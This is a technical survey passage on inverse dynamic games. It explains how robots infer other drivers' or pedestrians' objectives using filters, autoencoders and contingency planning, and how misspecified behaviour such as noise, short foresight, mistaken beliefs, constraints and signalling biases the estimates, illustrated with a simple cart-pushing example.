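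In simulation, the robot predicted the other players' paths better than one that picked an equilibrium at random, and adapting to the inferred equilibrium lowered every player's cost. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The filter also can't infer an equilibrium that no particle covers. If the particles represent cost weights, this problem gets worse with each added weight, because the particles have to cover another dimension.

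### The unscented Kalman filter

The observer can reduce computation by assuming that the posterior is Gaussian, which leaves only a mean and a covariance matrix to store. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) does this with an *unscented Kalman filter*. For $q$ unknowns, the filter picks $2q+1$ guesses called *sigma points*, which are the mean and, for each unknown, one point on either side of it. The observer solves the game for each sigma point and compares the predicted next states with the measured one.

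Let $\bar{x}$ be the average prediction, $P$ the covariance of the predictions including sensor noise, and $S$ the covariance between the guesses and the predictions. The mean $\mu$ then moves by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + S P^{-1}\,(x - \bar{x}).$$

If higher guesses led to predictions farther along the road, and the car is farther along than expected, the filter raises its estimate. This update doesn't require the derivative of the game solver.

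In the one-move pushing example, suppose the observer knows that $Q_2 = 1$ and estimates $Q_1$ at 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, take sigma points at 1 and 2 only. The cart would stop at 0.400 if $Q_1 = 1$ and at 0.286 if $Q_1 = 2$, so the average prediction is 0.343. The cart actually stops at 0.400, and the sensor's standard deviation is 0.02. The formula moves the estimate of $Q_1$ to 1.05 and shrinks its standard deviation to 0.17. This update requires solving two games, one for each sigma point.

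Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested the filter in simulated highway driving with three unknowns per driver: desired speed, desired lane, and a weight on closeness that they call aggressiveness. Within 12 seconds, the median error fell by a factor of 100 for speed and 20 for lane, but only by half for aggressiveness. The robot updated its estimates and its plan 38 times a second with three cars and 11 times a second with four. The sensor provided noisy measurements of the whole state, and the researchers left partial observation to future work.

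Aggressiveness is hard to infer while the cars are far apart, because the weight on closeness has no effect on their motion. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the weight becomes visible as soon as it starts to matter. Their argument is reasonable when cars converge gradually on a highway, but less reassuring at a junction, where the driver's goal can become visible only after the robot has committed itself.

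The robot can use the covariance to decide how much distance to keep from other cars. The sigma points have already produced a set of possible paths for each car, so the robot fits an ellipse around the predicted positions at each future step and stays outside it. If the human driver might either cut in or hold back, the ellipse is large and the robot slows down. As the estimate improves, the ellipse shrinks and the robot speeds up again.

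A single Gaussian has the wrong shape when there are two clearly separate goals. Suppose the "straight on" and "left" goals are 20 metres apart and equally likely. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centred halfway between them, with a standard deviation of 10 metres along the line joining them, so it gives the highest probability to a spot where no driver is heading. Avoiding the ellipse can still keep the robot safe, but it also rules out road that neither path would use. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest extending their method to a mixture of Gaussians.

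### An autoencoder with a game solver inside

Both filters solve games while the interaction is going on. Liu and colleagues move that work to a training phase. They use an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an observation into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the observation from them. In a *variational* autoencoder, the encoder returns a probability distribution over those numbers instead of one set of values. For the junction, the parts are:

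- The encoder takes 15 time steps of both cars' positions and headings and returns the mean and covariance of a Gaussian.
- The *latent variable* $z$ is a list of 16 numbers drawn from that Gaussian. The numbers have no physical meaning. Before any data arrive, $z$ follows a standard Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one in every entry.
- The decoder network turns $z$ into an objective $\theta$, here the two coordinates of the other driver's goal.
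- The solver layer solves the game for $\theta$ and returns the cars' paths.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid y)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over the recorded interactions. Here $q(z \mid y)$ is the encoder's Gaussian and $p(z)$ is the standard one. The first term is high when the solver's paths match the measurements. The second is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the encoder's answer is from the prior. An uninformative observation can't improve the first term much, so the second keeps the answer close to the prior.

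Training does not require labels for the drivers' true goals. The decoder can reproduce the observed paths only by giving the solver layer goals that would lead to them, so $\theta$ comes to represent those goals. Training does require the gradient of the match with respect to the networks' parameters, which is computed by using implicit differentiation to backpropagate through the solver.

The observer needs the solver only during training, to turn a goal into a path that can be compared with the data. At run time, the observer applies the trained encoder once to the measurements, draws as many values of $z$ as it wants, and decodes them into goals. In a four-car demonstration, Liu and colleagues updated the whole belief about 150 times a second.

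The posterior over goals can have several peaks even when the posterior over $z$ is a single Gaussian. Suppose $z$ is a single number, and the decoder maps negative values to the left-turn goal and positive values to the straight-ahead goal. A standard Gaussian over $z$ then gives each goal a probability of 50%. Shifting its mean to 1 raises the probability of the straight-ahead goal to 84%, and shifting it to 3 raises it to 99.9%.

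The same networks also supply the prior, since decoding draws from the standard Gaussian gives goals typical of the training data. If drivers at the real junction turn left more often than those in the recordings, the prior will be wrong. The method is fast, but it doesn't check the decoded goals against a solved game at run time. If a driver does something unlike anything in the training data, the encoder may still return a narrow but wrong distribution. An observer could guard against this by solving the game for a few decoded goals and comparing the resulting paths with the observations.

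### What the junction tests found

Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated encounters between a robot and a car that either turned left or went straight, with equal probability. They compared several ways of inferring the other driver's goal and planning with the result. The maximum-likelihood method used gradient descent through the game solver, as in the ramp-merging study. They counted an encounter as a collision if the robot and the other car came closer together than in any encounter where the robot knew the true goal. The table covers the encounters in which the other car turned left.

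| What the robot plans with | Collisions, other car arrives first | Collisions, robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The peak of the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, search started from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A draw from the prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood did hardly better than ignoring the other car's motion. Starting the search from a plausible goal helped little, because the prior then affects only the starting point.

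Planning with the peak of the posterior also relies on a single estimate, yet it avoided nearly all the collisions, so most of the gain came from using the prior in the estimate and a smaller part from planning with the whole distribution. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 encounters, in which case the top two rows would differ by a single collision. The second column gives somewhat better evidence for the full posterior, since its percentages are consistent with 580 encounters, with 5 collisions for the full posterior and 13 for the peak.

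Jain and colleagues measure efficiency by the robot's own cost, which they plot. When the other car turned left and arrived first, both posterior-based planners had lower costs than the maximum-likelihood planners, and the planner using the full posterior had a slightly higher cost than the one using only its peak. When the robot arrived first, the full-posterior planner was more efficient than the peak planner. A robot that committed to the peak sometimes sped up at the same moment as the other car, and then both had to brake. When the other car went straight on, the peak planner had the lowest cost, because the robot using the full posterior sometimes made room for a left turn that the other car didn't make.

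The paper gives no error figures for the inferred goals. Its evidence for better inference is a sample run and a second test on a highway. In the sample run, the posterior starts with two peaks and settles on the correct one as the car begins to turn. In the highway test, a rear car has a desired speed near either 6 or 14 metres per second and must not hit the car in front. When the front car is faster, the posterior narrows to the rear driver's true preference. When the front car holds up the rear one, the posterior stays broad, with two peaks, and resembles the prior. It should stay broad if, for example, the front car drives at 4 metres per second, because a driver with either preference would be stuck behind it.

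### Adding a camera

When a car has only just come into view, there is almost no motion to learn from, but a camera may already show a turn signal or the type of vehicle. An observation model for such pictures would be hard to write down, because the same path can go with any weather, paintwork or road. Jain and colleagues instead let the autoencoder learn how pictures relate to paths. A ready-made vision network turns each picture into 768 numbers, the encoder takes these along with the recorded path, and a second decoder reconstructs those numbers from $z$. Because $z$ is used to reconstruct both the picture's numbers and the path, it captures whatever they have in common.

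In the first test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so color served as a turn signal. With pictures, the posterior was narrow and correct as soon as the other car appeared. When that car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0% with pictures and 1.57% without them.

The second test used a weaker cue. A fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left because of a height limit, and the cars turned left half the time. Before any motion, an observer without a camera should give "straight on" a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. A picture raises this to 100% for a truck and lowers it to 50% for a car. When cars turned left, the collision rate was 0.58% with pictures and 1.73% without.

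Each planner had only 500 runs per test, so these rates come from only a few collisions, probably one against three in the truck test. The effect on comfort is clearer. When the picture showed that the other vehicle would go straight, the robot drove on without first steering aside for a possible left turn.

### Gaussian updates without solving a game

Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, avoid both the training phase and the game solver. They start from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for feedback play, which is linear in the weights when the states and controls are known. Each new sample gives a few equations for each player,

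$$y = \Phi W + \eta,$$

where $W$ holds the unknown weights of the player's value function, state cost and effort cost. The numbers in $y$ and $\Phi$ come from the recorded motion, with one effort weight fixed to set the scale. The term $\eta$ is Gaussian noise that allows for imperfect play and approximation errors.

If the prior for $W$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $C$, the posterior is exactly Gaussian too. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of $\eta$, the update is

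$$K = C\Phi^\top(\Phi C \Phi^\top + \Sigma)^{-1}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + K(y - \Phi m), \qquad C \leftarrow (I - K\Phi)\,C.$$

The observer can then discard the sample, because $m$ and $C$ contain all that the model can use from it.

The one-move pushing example has a similar equation, $-u_1 = x(2)\,Q_1$. Suppose the prior for $Q_1$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and $\eta$ has standard deviation 0.1. After a round with a push of −0.4 and a final position of 0.4, the mean for $Q_1$ is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24. After a second round that starts at 2, with a push of −0.8 and a final position of 0.8, the mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.11.

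A single peak is less of a limitation here than at the junction, because when every control is recorded, the weights that fit exactly form a line, a plane or a larger flat set, never two separate points (see the section on solution sets). A Gaussian can represent such a set by staying wide along the directions that the data don't constrain. Along those directions, $\Phi$ adds no information, so the posterior keeps the prior's spread.

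However, the method needs much more data than the others because it requires the full state, its rate of change and both players' controls. Like the residual method, it measures how badly the weights violate the equilibrium equations, not how far the predicted path is from the observed one. The width of the posterior therefore depends on the assumed size of $\eta$. If the assumed size is too small, the observer will be overconfident.

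Bianchin and colleagues tested the method on a linear-quadratic game with two players and four state variables. They let player 2 learn player 1's costs from the first 30 samples (0.3 seconds), starting from a prior centred on typical costs. They then drew 10,000 sets of weights from the posterior and simulated six seconds of motion for each. The *forecast envelope* is the smallest range, for each variable at each time step, that contains all 10,000 simulated trajectories. They prove that, with 99% confidence, at most 5.31% of further trajectories drawn from the posterior would leave the envelope at any point.

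The bound on the share of new futures that might leave the envelope depends mainly on the number of limits in the envelope and the number of simulated futures. The envelope has an upper and a lower limit for each of four variables at about 60 time steps, or roughly 480 limits, and a different simulated future could set each one. With 10,000 simulated futures, the bound is therefore close to 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8%. With only 1,000, the same theorem gives a bound of about 52%.

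This guarantee applies to behavior drawn from the posterior, and the real agent may behave differently. If player 1 cares about something the model omits, or isn't playing a feedback equilibrium, its true path may leave the envelope far more often than 5.31% of the time. Simulating more futures would tighten the bound but wouldn't make the posterior more accurate.

### Planning for several possibilities at once

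A robot with probabilities for several objectives must still choose one set of controls for the next moment. It could act on the most probable objective, which is risky, or look for one fixed plan that is acceptable under all of them. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2020) attaches a probability to each candidate objective so that the robot can account for all of them. But a single plan for all cases can be more cautious than necessary. For example, if a pedestrian in the road may walk either left or right, a car that must avoid both possible paths for the whole plan has to brake hard, even though the driver will know a second later which way is clear.

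Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, let the plan branch. The robot makes one plan for each candidate $\theta$, and all the plans must use the same controls until a *branching time* $t_b$, when the robot expects to know the truth:

$$\min_{u_\theta}\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J_R(u_\theta, v_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_\theta(t) = u_{\theta'}(t) \;\text{ for all } \theta, \theta' \text{ and } t < t_b.$$

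Here $b(\theta)$ is the robot's current probability for $\theta$, $J_R$ is its cost, and $v_\theta$ contains the controls of a person with objective $\theta$, who responds optimally to the robot's plan $u_\theta$. With $t_b = 1$, the plans have no steps in common, and the robot has to choose one without knowing $\theta$. If $t_b$ is the end of the plan, the robot has a single plan for all values of $\theta$.

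In the two-move pushing example, suppose player 1 is a robot with $Q_1 = 1$ that thinks its partner is equally likely to have $Q_2 = 0$ and never push, or to have $Q_2 = 2$ and care a lot. If the robot knew which partner it had, its first push would be 0.60 or 0.36, respectively. If its plan branches after the first move, its first push is 0.51. The cart then stands at 0.49 or 0.21, which reveals the partner's type, and the robot's second push is 0.25 or 0.07, respectively. A plan without a branch would use a second push of 0.17 in both cases.

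To estimate the branching time, the robot treats the path it predicts for each candidate as future measurements and applies Bayes' rule step by step. For each path, it finds when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold, and it uses the latest of these times. It then carries out only the first control, takes a new measurement, and plans again.

In simulations of a pedestrian in the road and of highway overtaking, planners that considered every candidate failed in fewer than 1% of runs, while those that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. The branching plans also achieved lower values of the robot's cost function than a single fixed plan made to cover all cases. A version given the true branching time did better still, so a better estimate of that time could improve the results.

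The robot plans for new information but has no incentive to seek it, because the branching time is fixed while it solves the game, so a probing action can't bring the answer sooner in that calculation. The model also assumes, as *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) does, that all uncertainty disappears at once. But when a robot is unsure about two pedestrians, one behind the other, it usually learns about the nearer one first.

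*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) gives each uncertain agent its own branching time. In 100 simulated crossings with two such pedestrians, the robot got past both safely in 94% of runs, compared with 66% with a single branching time. The solver handles the different cases in parallel, then makes the shared parts of the plans agree. Planning took an average of 0.46 seconds per step, compared with 1.72 with a single branching time, but this is still more than twice the simulation's 0.2-second time step.

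The number of cases is the main obstacle to larger scenes. Four cars with two possible intentions each give 16 combinations. Computing time in the original method grows roughly with the cube of the problem's size, so 16 combinations would take about 4,000 times as long as one. Lechardoy and colleagues needed a median of 2.14 seconds per step for a highway scene of this kind. Both methods also require a finite list of intentions, so an observer with a continuous posterior must first reduce it to a few representative goals. Jain and colleagues sorted their thousand samples into two groups, which suits a junction where cars go straight or turn left but leaves no branch for a driver who makes a U-turn.

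## What happens when agents do not behave as the model assumes?

Every method so far models agents as minimising their costs, seeing the whole game ahead, knowing each other's objectives and settling on one equilibrium. Real agents may do none of this. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the model and how agents really choose. The observer can usually adjust only the weights, so the inferred objectives also reflect the agents' habits, mistakes and misunderstandings.

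Some of the mismatch also shows up as poor fit. Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that the model predicts for weights $\theta$, and suppose that agents with true weights $\theta^*$ really produce $D(\theta^*) + \Delta$. If the departure $\Delta$ is small, the least-squares estimate is off by about

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx (J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top \Delta,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the predicted data with respect to the weights. Any part of $\Delta$ that a change in the weights could imitate goes into the weights and leaves no trace in the fit. Only the rest appears as misfit. With the one-move pushing example and both pushes recorded, there are two measurements and two weights, so there is no rest. Almost whatever the players do, some pair of numbers fits perfectly. The open-loop fit to feedback players was a milder case, with a weight 7% too low and a misfit too small to notice.

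The usual fix is to add an unknown to the model, such as a noise level or a belief, that describes how the agents depart from the assumed behavior. The data then have to determine that unknown too, so a fix that removes a bias can create a new ambiguity.

### Agents who choose imperfectly

People don't push with exactly the force that minimises their cost. A *maximum-entropy* model lets them choose any action but makes costlier ones less likely:

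$$p(u_i \mid u_{-i}) = \frac{e^{-\beta J_i(u_i,\,u_{-i})}}{\int e^{-\beta J_i(u,\,u_{-i})}\,du}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks low-cost actions. As $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches exact optimisation, and when $\beta$ is zero, the agent ignores its costs. The model is called maximum-entropy because its distribution is the most spread out of all those with the same average cost. The follower in the probing example chose its actions this way. Mehr and others (2023) give forward and inverse solutions for dynamic games based on the same principle.

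In the one-move pushing example, the formula makes player 1's push Gaussian. Its mean is the best response to player 2's average push, and its variance is $1/(\beta(Q_1 + R_1))$, where $R_1$ is player 1's effort weight. With all of player 1's weights at 1 and $\beta = 50$, player 1's pushes average −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Player 2's pushes average −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

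Suppose an observer has an exact record of thousands of such rounds and applies the residual method, which assumes perfect choices. The estimates settle at 0.85 for $Q_1$ and 0.83 for $Q_2$, instead of 1 for both. When player 1 pushes too hard, the cart ends up closer to the mark, so the record contains hard pushes alongside short remaining distances. Under the equilibrium condition, harder pushes should go with longer remaining distances, so least squares fits the data with a lower weight. More rounds don't remove this bias. The maximum-entropy model avoids it because it allows for the scatter and fits the average pushes, which are still the equilibrium ones.

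Strong preferences and careful choices look alike here too, since only the product of $\beta$ and the costs appears in the formula. A player with weights of 1 and $\beta = 50$ behaves exactly like one with weights of 2 and $\beta = 25$. Fixing the effort weight at 1 removes this ambiguity in theory, and $\beta$ can then be estimated from the spread. But some software fixes $\beta$ instead. If a tired player's $\beta$ fell from 50 to 25, the weights estimated by that software would halve, as if the player now cared half as much about everything, including its own effort, and the fit would be just as good.

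The formula also covers only errors that scatter around the best choice. Suppose player 1's grip slips, so that it always pushes a tenth less than is best, and player 2 has adjusted to this. The pushes are then −0.353 and −0.216, and weights of 0.82 and 1 fit them exactly, so an observer would mistake the slip for a weaker preference. The next section discusses the general result that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from its planning errors.

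### Agents who look only a short way ahead

A driver who brakes late for a junction may not mind hard braking, or may not have thought about the junction sooner. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* allows for the second possibility with the discount factor described earlier, which multiplies player $i$'s cost at step $t$ by $\gamma_i^t$.

In the two-move pushing example, suppose both players have weights of 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, under open-loop play. The position after a push is discounted one step more than the push itself, so both players push less than players with full foresight would. The cart goes from 1 to 0.458 to 0.241, instead of to 0.323 and 0.129. An observer who records every push but assumes full foresight estimates both position weights at about 0.53, roughly half their true value. With those estimates, the full-foresight model's prediction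 is off by only about 0.01 at each later position, so an observer with a rough sensor would not notice the error.

With an exact record, two moves are enough to separate foresight from preference. Player 1's second push gives $Q_1\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and its first push gives $Q_1\gamma_1^2 = 0.36$, so $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $Q_1 = 1$. But if the observer overestimates the first push by 0.01, the estimates become $\gamma_1 = 0.67$ and $Q_1 = 0.90$.

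In the paper's simulation, two short-sighted students, each with a discount factor of 0.6, cross a junction diagonally over 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. The researchers held the other parameters at their true values and plotted the misfit for every pair of discount factors. The misfit was lowest at the true pair, but that point lay in a long, narrow valley where the misfit hardly changed as long as the two factors were similar and both above about 0.5. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulls the factors towards 1, which amounts to a prior belief that people look far ahead.

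They compared the method with one that fixes every discount factor at 1, using 2,500 noisy observation sequences from the simulated crossing. When only positions were observed, their method recovered paths about 30% more accurately. The real-world test used drone footage of a junction in Aachen, where two pedestrians crossed while one car waited to turn and another queued behind it. This test gave the one-third cut in path error mentioned earlier. Estimating foresight also generally improved estimates of where each person was heading, although the researchers had to use each person's last recorded position in place of their true goal.

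A model with an extra free parameter should reproduce a path at least as well as the same model without it, so the gain in path accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The goal estimates are more persuasive because the method doesn't fit them directly. Neither result shows that the discount factors are right. The same discounted cost can describe a person who can't see far ahead or one who can but cares less about the future. The discount factor reflects what the person wants only in the second case.

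### Agents who misjudge each other

A Nash equilibrium requires each player to predict the others correctly, which normally means knowing their objectives. Suppose both players in the one-move pushing example have weights of 1, but each wrongly thinks that the other doesn't care where the cart stands. Each expects no help, so player 1 pushes by 0.5 and player 2 by a third. The cart stops at 0.167, closer to the mark than at the equilibrium.

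An observer who assumes that the players know each other's objectives would infer $Q_1 = 0.5/0.167 = 3$ and $Q_2 = 2(0.333)/0.167 = 4$, which fit both pushes exactly. The observer would then predict that player 1 would push by 0.75 if it moved the cart alone, but it would actually push by 0.5.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* infers both each agent's objective and its beliefs about the others' objectives. It assumes that each agent solves the game implied by its own objective and beliefs, then plays its own part of the resulting equilibrium. The observer looks for the objectives and beliefs that best explain the agents' combined motion, using the derivative of a game solver for each agent's imagined game.

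In the motivating example, two drivers on a two-lane road want the same lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants, and they block each other. An observer who assumes that each driver knows what the other wants may conclude that both are happy in their current lanes. In 64 simulations that varied the degree of misunderstanding, a lane change was often still possible when the misunderstanding was small, but large misunderstandings often led to deadlock.

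How well the wrong model fits depends on how wrong the beliefs are. For linear-quadratic games with a noise-free record of all controls, the paper proves that the best fit under mutual knowledge has a misfit of at most

$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}(M_i - M)}{\sigma_{\min}(M)}\,\|z_i\|\right)^2.$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of equilibrium conditions for the true objectives, $M_i$ is the matrix for the game that agent $i$ imagines, and $z_i$ is the solution agent $i$ computes. $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch or shrink a vector. The model therefore always fits well when the misunderstandings are small. In the paper's simulations the misfit grew as the beliefs diverged, but it doesn't have to grow, as the perfect fit to the two pushes shows.

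Inferring the beliefs brings back the ambiguity. If player 1 thinks that player 2's weight is $q$, then every pair with $Q_1 = 1 + q/2$ produces a push of 0.5. A player who cares moderately and expects no help acts like one who cares three times as much and expects plenty of it. In the lane-change simulation, the method's first estimate was that each driver believed the other was aiming for the middle of the road, which was wrong but explained the deadlock. One belief became clear when the second car began to change lanes. The estimate of the other belief never fully reached the true value, because that belief no longer affected how the cars drove once they separated.

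### Agents who are still learning about each other

Beliefs also change during an encounter. If player 2 is learning about player 1 while player 1 is learning about player 2, each is watching a moving target. Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, build an estimator for this case. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's control from a rule $\pi_2$, compares it with the control $u_2$ that it sees, and corrects its estimate $\hat\theta_2$ of the other's objective:

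$$\hat\theta_2 \leftarrow \hat\theta_2 - \alpha\,\big(\pi_2(x;\,\hat\theta_2,\,\hat\theta_1) - u_2\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial\hat\theta_2}.$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The important term is $\hat\theta_1$, agent 1's running estimate of what agent 2 currently believes about agent 1's objective. Other methods use agent 1's true objective instead, which assumes that agent 2 already knows it.

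In the pushing example, player 2 pushed by a third because it expected no help. If player 1 assumes that player 2 knows $Q_1 = 1$, it wrongly infers from that push that $Q_2 = 2$. If player 1 realises that player 2 still believes $Q_1 = 0$, it correctly infers that $Q_2 = 1$.

The main comparison used 300 simulations of two cars crossing a junction. Each car had a randomly chosen weight on keeping its distance and had no access to the other car's weight.

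| What the cars do | Collisions | Average time to cross | Average control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know each other's weights from the start | 0 | 1.497 s | 5.00 |
| Learn, assuming the other is informed | 13 | 1.593 s | 4.92 |
| Plan for the worst case, without learning | 2 | 1.651 s | 6.23 |
| Learn, allowing for the other's learning | 4 | 1.599 s | 4.86 |
| Also signal their own weights | 0 | 1.499 s | 5.44 |

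Soltanian and Zhang also prove that their estimates converge if each agent's rule is linear in its own unknown, the step size is small enough, and the behaviour is varied enough. Estimates that treat the other agent as informed may not converge for any step size.

Each agent must know how the other learns and what it believed at the start. In a lane-merging test, the estimates still converged in all 50 runs when each car's guess at the other's starting estimate was off by up to 70%. With larger errors, the estimates began to diverge. Both cars also saw every state and control exactly and ran the same kind of algorithm. None of these conditions holds with a human driver, so the results are good evidence about pairs of robots but provide little evidence yet about people.

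### Several equilibria for the same costs

Like the two robots swapping places, two people who meet in a corridor can pass on either side at equilibrium. If they pass on the right, the observer may mistake a local custom for a personal preference. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until one of them visits a place where everybody passes on the left.

To allow for this, the observer can label the equilibria with a number $k$ and infer it together with the weights:

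$$p(\theta, k \mid y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid \theta, k)\; p(k \mid \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

Most inverse methods leave out $k$ and use whichever equilibrium the solver finds. The particle filter in the 2020 paper by Peters and colleagues instead treats $\theta$ as known and infers $k$. In their simulations of two people crossing paths, whoever goes first does slightly better, so neither equilibrium is better for both. For three people, Peters and colleagues found eight kinds of equilibrium: six in which the people pass one after another, one for each order, and two in which all three circle each other, clockwise or anticlockwise.

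An observer who assumes the wrong car goes first may find that the model fits the recording badly, because no reasonable weights will make the solver hold that car back. But if the weights can vary widely enough, the observer can often fit the recording by giving the driver who waited a strong aversion to closeness. A driver who merely let somebody through then looks timid. Several recordings of the same pair help, because timidity should persist across them while the order may change.

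Inferring the equilibrium can also hide errors in the costs. Peters and colleagues point out that a robot may model a pedestrian as indifferent between left and right when the pedestrian prefers one. The filter then attributes that preference to the choice of equilibrium. This helps to predict the pedestrian's next few steps but is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the pedestrian prefers. The simulated people also always agreed on an equilibrium, which real crowds may not do.

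*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) connects this problem with imperfect choice. People often settle for an option that is good enough, so a group may end up in an equilibrium that isn't the lowest-cost one. The maximum-entropy formula roughly estimates how often this happens. With $\beta = 10$, a route whose cost is 0.2 higher than that of the best route is about $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely, so people choosing between the two would take it about one time in eight. The method tracks several local equilibria and updates their probabilities from past observations. The paper demonstrates it on collision avoidance and autonomous racing.

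### A preference or a limit?

A robot that always passes others at two metres may prefer to keep its distance, or it may have a rule against coming any closer. If keeping that distance required a very long detour, only a robot with a preference would pass closer.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer knows the costs and has to find the limits. They use the equilibrium conditions differently from the residual method. If an agent's action would not be optimal under the known costs without a limit, a limit must have stopped it. In the one-move pushing example, suppose the observer knows that $Q_1 = 1$ and sees player 1 push by 0.3, with the cart stopping at 0.467. Without a limit, $-0.3 + 0.467$ would have to equal zero. It equals 0.167, so player 1 would have pushed harder if it could, and the limit is exactly 0.3. If the cart had started at 0.5, player 1 would have pushed by 0.2 and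 satisfied its condition, and the observer would have learned only that the limit is at least 0.2.

When each robot has a forbidden zone with flat sides around it, the other robots must stay beyond at least one of those sides at every step, but the observer doesn't know which side constrains them. Zhang and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable for each possibility, which turns the search into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem with good solvers. For circular zones, the solver took 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with 100. Box-shaped zones took longer, with ten agents requiring 5.37 seconds.

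Several limits often fit the demonstrations, so the method treats a path as safe only if all of them allow it. Such a path is safe as long as the true limit is among them, which it must be when the costs and the equilibrium assumption are right. In one simulation, a planner using this method produced no unsafe paths, while one that used a single best estimate of the limit did. Zhang and colleagues also tried fitting steep costs in place of limits, and the resulting plans were unsafe.

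They prove that a limit can't be learned if it never affects the agents' behavior, just as a weight on closeness to other vehicles can't be learned from driving on an empty road. Their demonstrations were chosen so that the unknown limits did affect behavior, which may not be true of ordinary recordings.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the costs. A player with no limit and $Q_1 = 0.64$ would push by 0.3 too, so an observer who sees only one push can't distinguish that player from one with a limit and $Q_1 = 1$. Wrongly assuming $Q_1 = 1$ would lead the observer to infer a limit that doesn't exist, while ignoring a real limit would lead to inferring a preference that is too weak.

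### Agents who signal or conceal

An agent that knows it is being watched may move so as to be understood. In the signalling version of their method, Soltanian and Zhang add a term to each agent's cost,

$$J_i + \eta\,\big\|\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is what the other agent will believe about agent $i$ after the next move. The weight $\eta$ sets how much agent $i$ is willing to pay to correct that belief. They prove that a larger $\eta$ never makes the other agent's next estimate worse. With $\eta = 0.1$ there was one collision in the 300 crossings, and with $\eta = 1$ or 10 there were none. According to them, Jingqi Li and others (2024) studied a more one-sided version, in which an expert demonstrates its intent to a learner whose way of learning it knows.

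Signalling helps an observer who expects it but misleads one who doesn't. The cars used about 12% more control effort when signalling, and an outside observer could infer that they minded effort less. In the one-move pushing example, suppose player 1 pushes by 0.45 instead of 0.4 to show that it cares. An observer who takes the push at face value infers $Q_1 = 1.29$ and also $Q_2 = 1.14$, although player 2 did nothing unusual.

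Agents can also have reasons to hide their aims, as player 2 did in the probing example. None of the inverse methods described here account for a player who deliberately holds back, and they would fit a consistent pretence as well as they fit a sincere preference.

Chiu and Hale (2026), in *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study a more open form of concealment. Agents report their states and their targets to a shared computer, which works out everybody's equilibrium strategy. Each agent adds random noise to its reports. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that two nearby versions of the truth would produce almost equally likely reports. For any set of reports $S$, the mechanism $M$ must satisfy

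$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(\hat x) \in S] + \delta$$

for all paths $x$ and $\hat x$ within a chosen distance of each other. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. With a distance of one metre, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, their formula calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9 metres in each reported target position.

This protection is weaker than it may seem. The distance covers the whole path, so if an agent reports a fixed target 100 times, the recipient can average the reports and locate it to within about 19 centimetres. The noise hides only targets and states. The agents don't conceal their cost weights, because the computer needs them to find the equilibrium. The guarantee also doesn't apply to camera footage of the agents' movements.

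When the agents' objectives are closely aligned, the noise added for privacy raises an agent's long-run cost, as one would expect. More surprisingly, Chiu and Hale show that an agent's cost can fall when objectives conflict enough. An observer should therefore be most wary of self-reported goals when the agents' interests conflict, since some agents may do better when the reports are vague.

### What a second recording can expose

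All the errors in the one-move pushing example fit a single round perfectly. The table shows the values of $Q_1$ that the observer computes separately for each round after recording a second round with the cart starting at 2. The true value is always 1.

| What really happens | Inferred $Q_1$, start at 1 | Inferred $Q_1$, start at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's grip slips by a tenth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
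| Player 1 discounts the next step by 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Each player thinks the other is indifferent | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The same, but they learn the truth after one round | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Player 1 can't push harder than 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Player 1 signals in the first round only | 1.29 | 1.00 |

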